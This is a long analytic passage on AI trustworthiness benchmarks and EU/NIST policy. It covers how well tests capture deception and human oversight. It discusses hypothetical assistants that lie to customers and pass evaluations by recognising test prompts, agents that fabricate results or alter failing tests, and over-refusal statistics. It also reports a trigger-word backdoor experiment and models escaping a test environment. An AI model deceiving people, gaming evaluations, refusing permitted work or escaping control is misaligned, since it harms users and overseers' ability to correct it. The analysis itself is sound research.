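| Machine ethics | None | None | ETHICS; Jiminy Cricket |
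| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Adult |

Toxicity and machine ethics have no counterpart on either policy list, but researchers already had data sets for both. Toxicity was also one of HELM's metrics, and NIST added hateful content to its list of risks only in 2024. Several members of the team had helped build the data they used. Four had co-authored AdvGLUE, two had co-authored ETHICS, and four had co-authored Jiminy Cricket, a set of text-adventure games used as a second source for machine ethics. This helps explain why robustness takes up three of the eight categories while transparency, accountability and human oversight have none.

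The omission of oversight is the clearest sign that policy lists did not determine what DecodingTrust tests. Wang and colleagues summarize the White House blueprint as five principles: safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability and human-in-the-loop interventions. Their benchmark covers fairness, privacy and some aspects of safety, but not the last two principles, and they don't say why. The simplest explanation is that they started from what they could already measure and then pointed out where policymakers shared their concerns.

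### A model that behaves differently under test

The machine ethics test checks whether a model recognises wrongdoing in a text. Suppose an insurance company's AI assistant was rewarded in training for closing claims cheaply, and learned to tell some customers that their policy excludes flood damage when it doesn't. A tester then describes a clerk who lies to a customer about flood cover, and asks the assistant whether this is wrong. The assistant answers "wrong" and gets full marks. It can do this without knowing that it is being tested, because recognising a lie in a text doesn't require it to stop lying to customers.

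Jiminy Cricket was designed to test whether an agent playing a text-adventure game would act morally, so the agent had to choose what to do. DecodingTrust instead took 5,000 scenes from the games, each with an action already chosen and its result described, and asked the models to label the action good, bad or neutral. This made the answers easy to score, but the models no longer chose the actions, so the task was further from a test of conduct than the original.

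The labels are debatable. They treat harm to oneself as bad, as when a player leaps from a height and dies on the rocks. In a follow-up test of whether scenes contained an immoral action, GPT-3.5 failed to flag 88% of those with harm to oneself, which the team considered potentially very dangerous. But a person might reasonably call such a leap foolish or tragic without calling it immoral. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that concepts such as ethics and toxicity are subjective, and left the comparison with human judgements to future work.

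An assistant that can recognise a test can score well on it and still behave badly elsewhere. Suppose the insurance assistant has learned that questions demanding exactly "wrong" or "not wrong" come from testers. It answers these carefully and ignores any hostile instructions. It also disagrees with every stereotype and continues every unfinished sentence politely. Its scores for toxicity, bias and machine ethics would be close to 100, and none of them would fall if it lied to every customer the next day, because they depend only on its answers to the test prompts.

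This is true of any benchmark with fixed questions, though it does little harm if a model's answers are typical of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues also foresaw that developers might train a model on the published prompts so that it passes. They planned to generate new prompts and keep them private. A model could not pass those by memorising answers, but it could still pass by recognising the style of the questions.

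One of the team's experiments shows how such behaviour can escape notice. When the researchers planted the trigger word "cf" in the examples and explained in the instructions how it worked, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer for every text that contained the word but still classified 95% of ordinary texts correctly. A tester who checked only ordinary texts would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The researchers caught the behaviour because they had chosen the trigger. If a model had picked up a trigger in training, such as the absence of any sign of a test, nobody would know which word or situation to try.

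The hostile prompts do not fill this gap, because they measure whether a model obeys someone who asks it to misbehave, and the insurance assistant misbehaves without being asked. The prompts also reward disobedience that could be a drawback elsewhere. Developers use the system prompt to set a model's limits, and DecodingTrust uses it for many of its attacks. In the stereotype test, for example, the order to be biased appears only in the system prompt, so a model that ignored all system prompts would do well there but would be harder for its developer to control. One of the privacy tests does reward obedience. Its system prompt told the models to protect personal details, and GPT-4 complied for all 18 types of information. But none of the tests includes an instruction to stop a task in progress or accept a correction.

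### Why the team left these problems out

At least one of the researchers knew of such hazards. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author, had signed the 2022 Berkeley comments that asked NIST to restore its passage on catastrophic risks and the alignment of advanced AI. He also co-authored MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text-adventure games that measures how far an agent sacrifices ethical behaviour for rewards. The DecodingTrust team describes MACHIAVELLI in its review of earlier work but did not run it.

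The format of the tests is a more likely reason. The team mostly used fixed data sets with one or two rounds of conversation, and software could score the answers by comparing them with a label or passing them to a classifier. This let 19 people process half a million prompts per model. A test of whether a model keeps its promises, or reports honestly on its own work, needs a longer task and a reliable record of what the model did. Wang and colleagues put longer, interactive conversations first on their list of future work, but mainly to see whether the weaknesses they had found would get worse. Most of their other proposals for new tests concern attackers who mislead the model.

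The models' abilities at the time also mattered. In early 2023 most people used GPT-4 to answer questions, which gave it few chances to disable a monitoring system or falsify a record. A team that wanted to help hospitals and banks choose a model had good reason to begin with insults, leaked addresses and biased predictions, because these were already happening. But GPT-4 was capable of some strategic deception, as the simulated trading experiment showed that same year. To catch the model's lie, the experimenters had to give it a job and compare its report with its trades.

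## TrustLLM and TrustGen, benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, January 2024) proposed eight dimensions of trustworthiness for language models and introduced tests for six of them. It has no tests for the other two, transparency and accountability, because both are difficult to benchmark. Some of the same researchers published a successor, TrustGen, in February 2025. It adds a dimension called "advanced AI risk" but still leaves out transparency and accountability. By late 2026, researchers who test AI agents had begun to treat deception as a separate dimension.

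### Eight dimensions from 500 papers

Unlike the DecodingTrust team, Sun and colleagues explain how they chose their dimensions. They searched academic databases for papers from the previous five years, with keywords such as "large language models" and "trustworthy". Two researchers screened the results independently, and the team sorted the themes of the selected papers into categories. In all, they reviewed about 500 papers.

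| Dimension | Definition from NIST's 2023 framework? | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No | False statements, invented facts, flattery, correcting a user's errors |
| Safety | No | Resistance to jailbreaks and misuse, toxic output, needless refusals |
| Fairness | No | Stereotypes, salary predictions, taking sides between opinions |
| Robustness | Yes | Altered wording, unfamiliar material |
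| Privacy | Yes | Handling of private information, leaked email addresses |
| Machine ethics | No | Moral judgements, moral choices, recognising emotions |
| Transparency | Yes | Nothing |
| Accountability | No | Nothing |

The procedure is easier to check than an unexplained list, but a search for "trustworthy" mostly finds work by people who use that word. Researchers who study whether a model deceives its developers or resists being switched off more often write about "alignment" or "safety", so the search could easily have missed their work. The resulting list is good evidence of what researchers called trustworthiness in 2023, but weaker evidence of what would make a model deserve trust.

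The eight dimensions do not include human agency and oversight, the first of the EU's seven requirements. Sun and colleagues mention it once, near the end of the paper, in a list of remaining challenges.

### The tests and what they found

The team tested 16 models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to small models that anyone could download. The benchmark has more than 18 subcategories and uses 30 data sets, 25 of which came from earlier work. Four of these (AdvGLUE, ETHICS, Adult and the Enron emails) had already supplied much of DecodingTrust. When a question had a fixed answer, software searched the model's reply for keywords. For open-ended tasks, the team had ChatGPT or GPT-4 judge the reply, or used a classifier to detect refusals.

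Models that were good at ordinary language tasks also tended to score well on trustworthiness, and the rankings often resembled those on leaderboards for general ability. This is partly because a model has to understand a stereotype before it can reject it. The scores are therefore harder to interpret, because a more capable model, which would also be better at deceiving its users, can gain points without being any better disposed towards them.

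In TrustLLM, proprietary models generally beat open ones, although Meta's open Llama 2 models did better than proprietary ones on many tasks, partly because they were cautious. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Testing for this problem was an improvement on DecodingTrust, which had rewarded refusals without checking for it. Still, eight of TrustLLM's 27 kinds of task reward refusal, and only one penalises it.

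The results on moral judgement show how much a score depends on the details of a test. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 cases from ETHICS. It judged 67% of them correctly, recognising 93% of the acceptable actions but only 42% of the wrong ones. In DecodingTrust, it judged 96% of the shortest cases correctly. The two teams probably used different cases and prompts, but both published their figure as a measure of machine ethics.

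TrustLLM also asks models to choose an action, which is closer to a test of conduct. In one scenario, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal. GPT-4 and ChatGPT chose correctly in every clear-cut case of this kind. But the dishonest insurance assistant could also pass this test by saying what a good babysitter would do.

### Principles without a score

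Sun and colleagues argue that transparency is hard to evaluate because it has no universally accepted definition, different situations call for different amounts of it, and an evaluator would have to consider why people want the information. They discuss accountability through four obstacles that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: so many people contribute to a computer system that nobody can say who is at fault, every program has bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. As an example of the last, they cite the notice under ChatGPT's input box that the chatbot can make mistakes.

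These obstacles concern companies and their staff, as do most of the corresponding rules in policy documents. The EU guidelines recommend that companies open riskier systems to audit, and NIST recommends that organisations decide who is responsible for deactivating a system that misbehaves. A tester who types questions into a model can't find out whether a company has done either. If two banks use the same model, and one keeps full records of its decisions while the other keeps none, the model will still give both banks the same answers and get the same score.

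An assessor could score the companies instead. Sun and colleagues cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 project that grades AI developers on what they disclose. A tester can also check part of transparency with prompts. Under the EU's transparency requirement, AI systems should not pose as humans, and a tester can ask a model whether it is human. So the omission resulted from the format the team had chosen, in which each dimension had to produce a score for each of 16 models.

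The team also suggests that language models should explain and justify their own behaviour, as an accountable person would. This treats a company's duty as a property of its product, which Chris McClean had objected to in NIST's draft. In practice, a model trained to justify itself may also learn to give convincing reasons that have little to do with why it acted.

Other researchers can easily overlook a dimension that has no score. Sun and colleagues compare TrustLLM with 24 other benchmarks in a table that has rows only for the six dimensions they tested, and TrustLLM gets a tick in every row. A reader who looks only at this table would conclude that TrustLLM covers the whole subject, and would not learn that the paper names two more dimensions.

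### What researchers took from policy documents

TrustLLM's definitions of robustness, privacy and transparency closely follow NIST's framework, which the paper cites for all three. For privacy, the team changed NIST's wording to refer to "human and data autonomy", an odd phrase, since data have no autonomy to protect. But Sun and colleagues say they found the dimensions in the research literature, so they took mainly the wording of the definitions from NIST.

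Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give policy documents a larger role in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They studied what a language model learns about trustworthiness during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and they drew on AI governance work to decide what to look for. They cite the EU guidelines of 2019, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, Jessica Newman's Berkeley taxonomy, and NIST's framework, listed in their references under Elham Tabassi.

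Qian and colleagues then chose reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness, because these kept recurring in research on language models, including DecodingTrust and TrustLLM. Toxicity is on neither the EU's list nor NIST's. Accountability and transparency are on both lists, and Qian and colleagues name them as categories that offer guidance but did not study them. They acknowledge leaving out some of the EU's dimensions as a limitation. The governance documents gave them a reason to study trustworthiness and a general direction, but earlier benchmarks had more influence on the final list.

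Each dimension also became much narrower when the team matched it with a data set. For robustness, they took sentences from SST-2, which DecodingTrust had also used, and randomly switched the case of 5% of the letters. They then checked whether the model's internal activity differed between the original and altered sentences. The corresponding EU requirement, "technical robustness and safety", includes security against attack.

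The method itself is more promising for detecting deception than a questionnaire is. The researchers used 360 saved versions of one model from different points in its pre-training. For each version, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell from the model's internal activations whether a statement was true or false. Probes on the middle layers could do this well from an early stage. The team then calculated the average activation for true statements and for false ones, and used the difference to steer a finished chat model:

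*v = average activation (true) − average activation (false)*

*new activation = old activation + α × v*

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. A vector taken from halfway through pre-training raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model did slightly worse on the fairness and robustness tests. A probe like this might one day detect when a model's output contradicts its internal representations. But Qian and colleagues trained theirs on statements that people had labelled, and did not test whether it detects lies that serve the model's own purposes.

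### How TrustGen generates its tests

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, began by reviewing laws and official documents, such as the EU AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the practices of companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They found that the standards differed widely and sometimes conflicted, so they wrote their own guidelines. These cover legal compliance, ethical and social responsibility, risk management, design around users' needs, and adaptability.

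TrustGen, the team's next benchmark, scores models on the six dimensions that TrustLLM had tested, plus advanced AI risk. A review of laws and company policies thus led to nearly the same dimensions as a review of research papers. Policymakers and researchers may simply agree, but the team probably also kept what it already knew how to measure, since Yue Huang was a lead author of both benchmarks and TrustGen has no dimensions for legal compliance or design around users' needs.

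The main technical change is that TrustGen produces new test questions instead of relying on a fixed set. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model favours men when it recommends people for promotion:

1. The **metadata curator** gathers raw material, for example by sending a web-browsing agent to look for stereotypes about managers.
2. The **test case builder** turns this material into questions for the model.
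3. The **contextual variator** rewrites the questions in different forms, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

New questions, like the private prompts the DecodingTrust team had planned, stop a model from passing by memorising answers, but not from recognising that it is being tested. They also let testers keep up with new models without assembling new data sets by hand.

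Huang and colleagues scored 19 language models, 10 vision-language models (which accept both pictures and text) and 8 image generators. They report that open models had largely caught up with proprietary ones, and that the most advanced models now generally scored within 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

### The scores for advanced AI risk

The new dimension, advanced AI risk, is an exception to this pattern of models becoming more alike. Its scores range from 56 to 91, where a higher score means a more trustworthy model. No other column for language models has a range of more than 20 points.

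| Language model | Safety | Advanced AI risk | Average of all seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 88.3 | 90.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 81.6 |
| o1-mini | 96.1 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 88.5 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.4 | 55.7 | 78.6 |

Models that scored well on safety, which in TrustGen includes jailbreaks, toxicity and needless refusals, did not always score well on advanced AI risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the better models on safety but had the lowest score of all on advanced AI risk, the new dimension. Without that dimension, its average would be 82.4, almost the same as GPT-4o's 82.6. Including it put Claude four points behind. Comparing models by their average therefore requires knowing which dimensions went into it.

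A buyer can't tell from a single score per model whether the model lost points for misleading people, for trying to gain influence or for something else. The published table also seems to contain a mistake, because 16 of the 19 language models have identical scores for fairness and privacy, to two decimal places. Two unrelated sets of tests are very unlikely to produce that result, so one column is probably a copy of the other, and the averages include both.

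The team gave no score for advanced AI risk to image generators or vision-language models. This makes less sense for vision-language models than for image generators, which draw what users ask for and have few opportunities to mislead their developers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four others appear in both the language model and vision-language tables, and they are no less risky when a prompt includes an image. A company that consulted only the vision-language table would not see Claude's low score for advanced AI risk.

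### Flattery, honesty and strategic deception

TrustLLM and TrustGen both treat sycophancy, or flattering the user, as a matter of truthfulness, whereas MIRI had described it to NIST as misalignment. TrustLLM measures it in two ways. One test checks whether a model's answer keeps roughly the same meaning when the user presents himself as a different kind of person. The other uses 120 pairs of opposing opinions to measure how often the model changes its position to match the user's preference. Models that flattered less were also better at correcting factual errors in a user's question.

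These tests can catch a simple form of strategic deception. Suppose a man asks a model whether he can deduct his holiday from his taxes, and makes it clear that he hopes so. If the model says yes to him but no to someone who asks neutrally, it has probably told him something false to please him. The comparison works only when the deception depends on what the user wants, so it would miss a model that falsely tells everyone it has checked the tax rules.

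TrustGen adds a test of honesty and groups it under truthfulness, with sycophancy and hallucination. Truthfulness was the lowest of the seven scores for 17 of the 19 language models, with results between 59 and 68. Better information may help a model that invents facts, but it won't help one that conceals facts it already has. Developers can't tell from a single truthfulness score which of these problems a model has.

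### Deception in benchmarks for agents

*Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature survey, counted 18 different definitions of trust or trustworthiness and concluded that the field had moved from abstract principles to equally abstract taxonomies. Over the next year and a half, some researchers turned to the more concrete question of whether an agent's report on its work matches what it did.

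In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare agents to employees who lie to their superiors to look good or avoid punishment. The researchers tested agents built on 11 language models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or sources that did not match the request. The agents typically guessed results, ran simulations they had no basis for, switched to other sources without saying so, or fabricated files, rather than report that they couldn't finish. Instructions meant to prevent this reduced it only slightly. The programming assistant that alters a failing test is behaving the same way, and TrustLLM's short questions had little chance of detecting this behaviour.

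*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) later made deception a separate dimension, listing "agent deception detection" as one of the four dimensions of its audit. The audit uses records that benchmarks already save, including the agent's steps, its output and the code that graded it. To detect deception, it compares the agent's claim to have completed a task with an independently verified outcome. The researchers applied the audit to 108 professional tasks from one benchmark and 66 tasks from another. Far fewer results passed all four checks than the original scores suggested, and the original grading contained errors both for and against the agent.

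This kind of check finds false reports whatever their cause, which is useful to a customer but doesn't separate lies from mistakes. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark devoted entirely to deception, counts a model as deceptive only if it has the correct information but misleads people because the situation gives it an incentive to. This stricter definition is closer to strategic deception but harder to apply, since testers must first establish what the model knew. According to *DecepEval*, earlier research on trustworthiness had concentrated on unintentional hallucination and factual consistency.

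Not everyone who writes about trustworthy agents has made the same change. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) concentrates on safety with robustness and on privacy with system security, and treats value alignment, transparency, fairness and accountability as context. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), which draws on safety standards and the EU AI Act, keeps transparency and accountability, the two dimensions that TrustLLM could not score. It argues that claims about safety or security are hard to verify unless someone can reconstruct what the system did. This is easier with agents than with chatbots, because agents leave a trail of actions that an auditor can inspect, provided the agent can't edit it.

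Researchers have also made part of human oversight measurable. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes five properties for agents and defines safety as staying within an agent's permissions. A safe agent avoids unauthorised or irreversible actions and asks for confirmation before it makes a payment or sends a message to an outsider. The paper also treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, including its tools and safeguards, so a company would have to repeat the tests after giving the same model access to a bank account.

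An agent that asks for confirmation before it acts may still keep going when told to stop. The woman whose program keeps deleting her messages may well have approved the job at the beginning. Testers can count an agent's confirmation requests, but to find this fault they have to tell the agent to stop halfway through a task and see whether it does.

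## The EU code of practice and what existing benchmarks test

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its first general law on artificial intelligence. The Act repeats the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines, makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems, and bans several practices that members of the expert group had wanted to rule out. It covers loss of control separately, in its rules for the most capable models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how companies can follow those rules and lists loss of control as one of four risks they should always assess. A month later, researchers compared the code with six well-known benchmarks and found no questions in them about evading human oversight.

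### The seven requirements and the red lines in law

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law aims to foster trustworthy AI in Europe. The seven requirements appear in its preamble, in a passage the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Recital 27*. The recital renames them "principles" and describes them as non-binding. Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but the duties are in the articles.

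Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The button has to work, whereas under the expert group's 2018 draft it only had to exist.

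However, this duty doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The expert group's workshops had produced four main examples of red lines, and the law treats each differently. Article 5 bans social scoring and, with exceptions, bans the police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, for example by their faces. AI in disguise is legal, but since August 2026 Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Autonomous weapons are outside the Act, which doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

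Article 5 now has nine prohibitions. Eight took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who did not consent, followed in December 2026. The prohibition on harmful manipulation and deception would probably cover a chatbot that tricks lonely people into handing over their savings. It is much less likely to cover the programming assistant that alters a failing test, because it requires significant harm.

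### Separate rules for the most capable models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models are strictest for those with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the strictest rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

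The reason for including control is in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The 2019 objection that ordinary firms can do nothing about such risks is much weaker when the rules apply only to the few companies that build the most capable models.

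Those companies must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code explains how, but it is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law. The code's statement of objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. According to the same statement, following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law.

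CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. A company that follows this chapter goes through these main steps:

1. It writes a framework that sets out how it will manage systemic risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model and describes how each might lead to harm.
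3. It tests the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
5. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before it puts the model on the market.

As with NIST's framework, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but here it has to justify its criteria to a regulator.

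The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Earlier drafts also included the infringement of fundamental rights, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final text mentions fundamental rights only as one of the broad types of risk a company should examine. The 2019 guidelines had given fundamental rights priority over the kinds of risk now on the list of four.

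### How the code defines loss of control and deception

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, quoted here from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text, defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking and self-improvement. Self-improvement is only one of several causes here, unlike in the draft guidelines of 2018. Because the definition requires that humans can "reliably" shut a model down, a model that obeys only nine stop commands out of ten would not count as under control.

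The code covers deceptive behaviour, which NIST had deleted from its profile for generative AI a year earlier. It defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including when a model notices it is being evaluated and deliberately does badly. This definition would apply to the insurance assistant that misleads customers about flood cover. It would also seem to apply to a model that regularly gets the date of a law wrong, because it includes behaviour that serves a goal of evading oversight but doesn't require the model to have any goal. A single serious lie might not count as systematic.

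The chapter then lists characteristics of a model that could give rise to a systemic risk:

- **Capabilities**, or what a model can do: offensive hacking; CBRN and other weapons; serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including whether it is being evaluated; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; processing several kinds of data, such as text and images; using tools; and controlling physical systems.
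- **Propensities**, or what a model tends to do: acting against human intent; acting against human values; using its capabilities harmfully; hallucinating or spreading misinformation; discriminating; performing unreliably; disregarding the law; pursuing goals, resisting changes to them or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; and failing to coordinate with them or coming into conflict.

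The distinction is useful because the two need different tests. A tester can tell a model to switch off a monitoring program to see whether it is able to, but has to give it some other task and watch to learn whether it tends to. Under the chapter, companies should also consider whether their results hold outside the test environment, and use methods that limit deception by the model during the evaluation. None of the policy documents discussed so far had included that.

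The definition of loss of control still leaves much open to interpretation. Apollo Research observed that the term appears in the code, in American bills and in some AI companies' policies, but that policymakers have no shared understanding of it that they could act on. The woman whose program keeps deleting her messages has lost control of it, but her mailbox alone would not qualify as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The same fault in a model that runs millions of mailboxes might qualify. Her program is also unlikely to count as a high-risk system under Article 14, so neither set of rules gives her much protection.

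### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

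The new powers came shortly after a case of the kind the code describes. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, later referred to agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

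The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who chaired the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. With so few evaluators, the office will depend heavily on the tests that companies choose and report, so it matters what the available tests measure.

### COMPL-AI and the requirements nobody could measure

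In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues tried to turn the Act into benchmarks. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, searched the law for requirements that apply to a language model. They sorted these under the principles in Recital 27 and matched them with existing tests where they could. They left out one of the seven principles, accountability, because the recital mentions it without explaining it.

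The first principle, human agency and oversight, requires that people can appropriately control how AI systems work. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that it "does not impose any technical requirements on the base models", since it concerns society and the system as a whole. A later overview, *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), repeats this conclusion in a table that lists no technical requirement for human agency. The conclusion makes sense for a chatbot, which stops by itself at the end of each answer, but it makes less sense for an agent that sends emails and edits files for hours, because whether the agent stops when told to depends partly on the model.

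Control came up again under technical robustness, as "corrigibility". In AI safety, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Guldimann and colleagues found the word in Article 7, on how the Commission may extend the list of high-risk uses. One factor there is whether the outcome of using a system is "easily corrigible or reversible". A refused loan is corrigible in this sense if the bank can still grant it, even if nobody can correct the software. The researchers nevertheless treated corrigibility as a property a model should have. They could not test it, because they found no clear technical definition or benchmark and because it depends on the rest of the system. They asked other researchers to work on it.

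Explainability had no suitable test either, because a model's own account of its answer is often unreliable. For interpretability, the team measured calibration, as HELM had done. If a model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. The measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

*calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × | accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group |)*

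This helps a user decide how far to rely on an answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached it.

Some other tests gave all 12 models the same score. Every model got a perfect score for protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. Every model got zero for traceability, because none marked its text with a hidden watermark. Another test, for covert AI, used 74 situations in which a model had to deny being human. Claude 3 Opus did so every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 59% of cases, and Yi-34B, an open Chinese model, in 36%.

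No model met all the requirements. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, an average over five principles:

*(0.83 robustness + 1.00 privacy + 0.71 transparency + 0.68 fairness + 0.98 wellbeing) / 5 = 0.84*

The average leaves out human oversight and includes a perfect privacy score from tests that Guldimann and colleagues considered largely ineffective. Without the privacy score, the average would be 0.80. They warned that the scores have no legal force. They hoped the Act would lead researchers to build the missing tests, and offered their work as a starting point for the code of practice, which was still being drafted.

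### How Bench-2-CoP counted the questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) worked in the opposite direction, starting with benchmarks that companies already used and identifying which items on the code's lists each question tests. The team, based mainly at Sapienza University of Rome and the company DEXAI, first searched the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the tests these companies report. It left out coding and mathematics tests, which it considered less relevant to safety.

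Five of the six benchmarks came from this search. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, BBQ tests for social bias, Big Bench Hard collects difficult reasoning tasks, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The team added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, to see whether recent benchmarks fit the code better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

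Nobody could label that many by hand, so the team used a language model as a judge. Human experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions. Three models then labelled the same sample, and the team compared their answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the team had it label the whole collection. The model could give a question several labels or none. The team used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, slightly fewer than in the final code. The team's list has no capability for infringing fundamental rights, and it combines misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values.

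Most of the labels concerned a few familiar problems. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them. Several others had very few, with 5 questions on autonomy, 11 on self-reasoning, 15 on power-seeking, 17 on CBRN weapons and 31 on hacking.

### Averages and totals

According to Prandi and colleagues, the benchmarks devote on average 61.6% of their relevant questions to hallucination and 31.2% to unreliable performance. The table lists the percentages behind these averages, each as a share of all the questions in one benchmark.

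| Benchmark | Questions | Hallucination | Unreliable performance | Discriminatory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 6,511 | 2,330 (35.8%) | 4,773 (73.3%) | 20 (0.3%) |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 4,018 (6.9%) | 802 (1.4%) | 54,202 (92.7%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 9,094 (83.0%) | 754 (6.9%) | 179 (1.6%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1,852 (74.1%) | 1,855 (74.2%) | 8 (0.3%) |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 88,648 (76.6%) | 27,816 (24.0%) | 1,366 (1.2%) |
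| TruthfulQA | 790 | 738 (93.4%) | 58 (7.3%) | 56 (7.1%) |
| **Average of the six shares** | | **61.6%** | **31.2%** | **17.2%** |
| **All questions pooled** | **194,955** | **106,680 (54.7%)** | **36,058 (18.5%)** | **55,831 (28.6%)** |

The published averages are therefore shares of all questions, not only the relevant ones. Unreliable performance comes second in the average, but bias comes second when all the questions are pooled, because BBQ is so large. Prandi and colleagues preferred the average because MMLU makes up 59% of the collection and would dominate a pooled total. But an average gives TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700.

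The study's pooled total appears to include almost 100,000 auxiliary questions that MMLU's makers supplied for training models. MMLU's standard test has only 14,042 questions, and a company's reported MMLU score doesn't depend on the auxiliary ones.

The difference is greatest for the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It accounts for 12.3% in the average but less than 1% of the pooled total, because all 1,852 of its questions come from Humanity's Last Exam. The hallucination label also appears on 1,852 questions in that benchmark, and the unreliable performance label on 1,855, so the judge probably attached all three labels to the same questions. These are mostly difficult academic problems, and a model's answer to an algebra problem is no evidence of whether it would use its abilities to hurt someone. The human experts had labelled only 30 questions from this benchmark, so such a mistake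 would hardly have affected the kappa scores.

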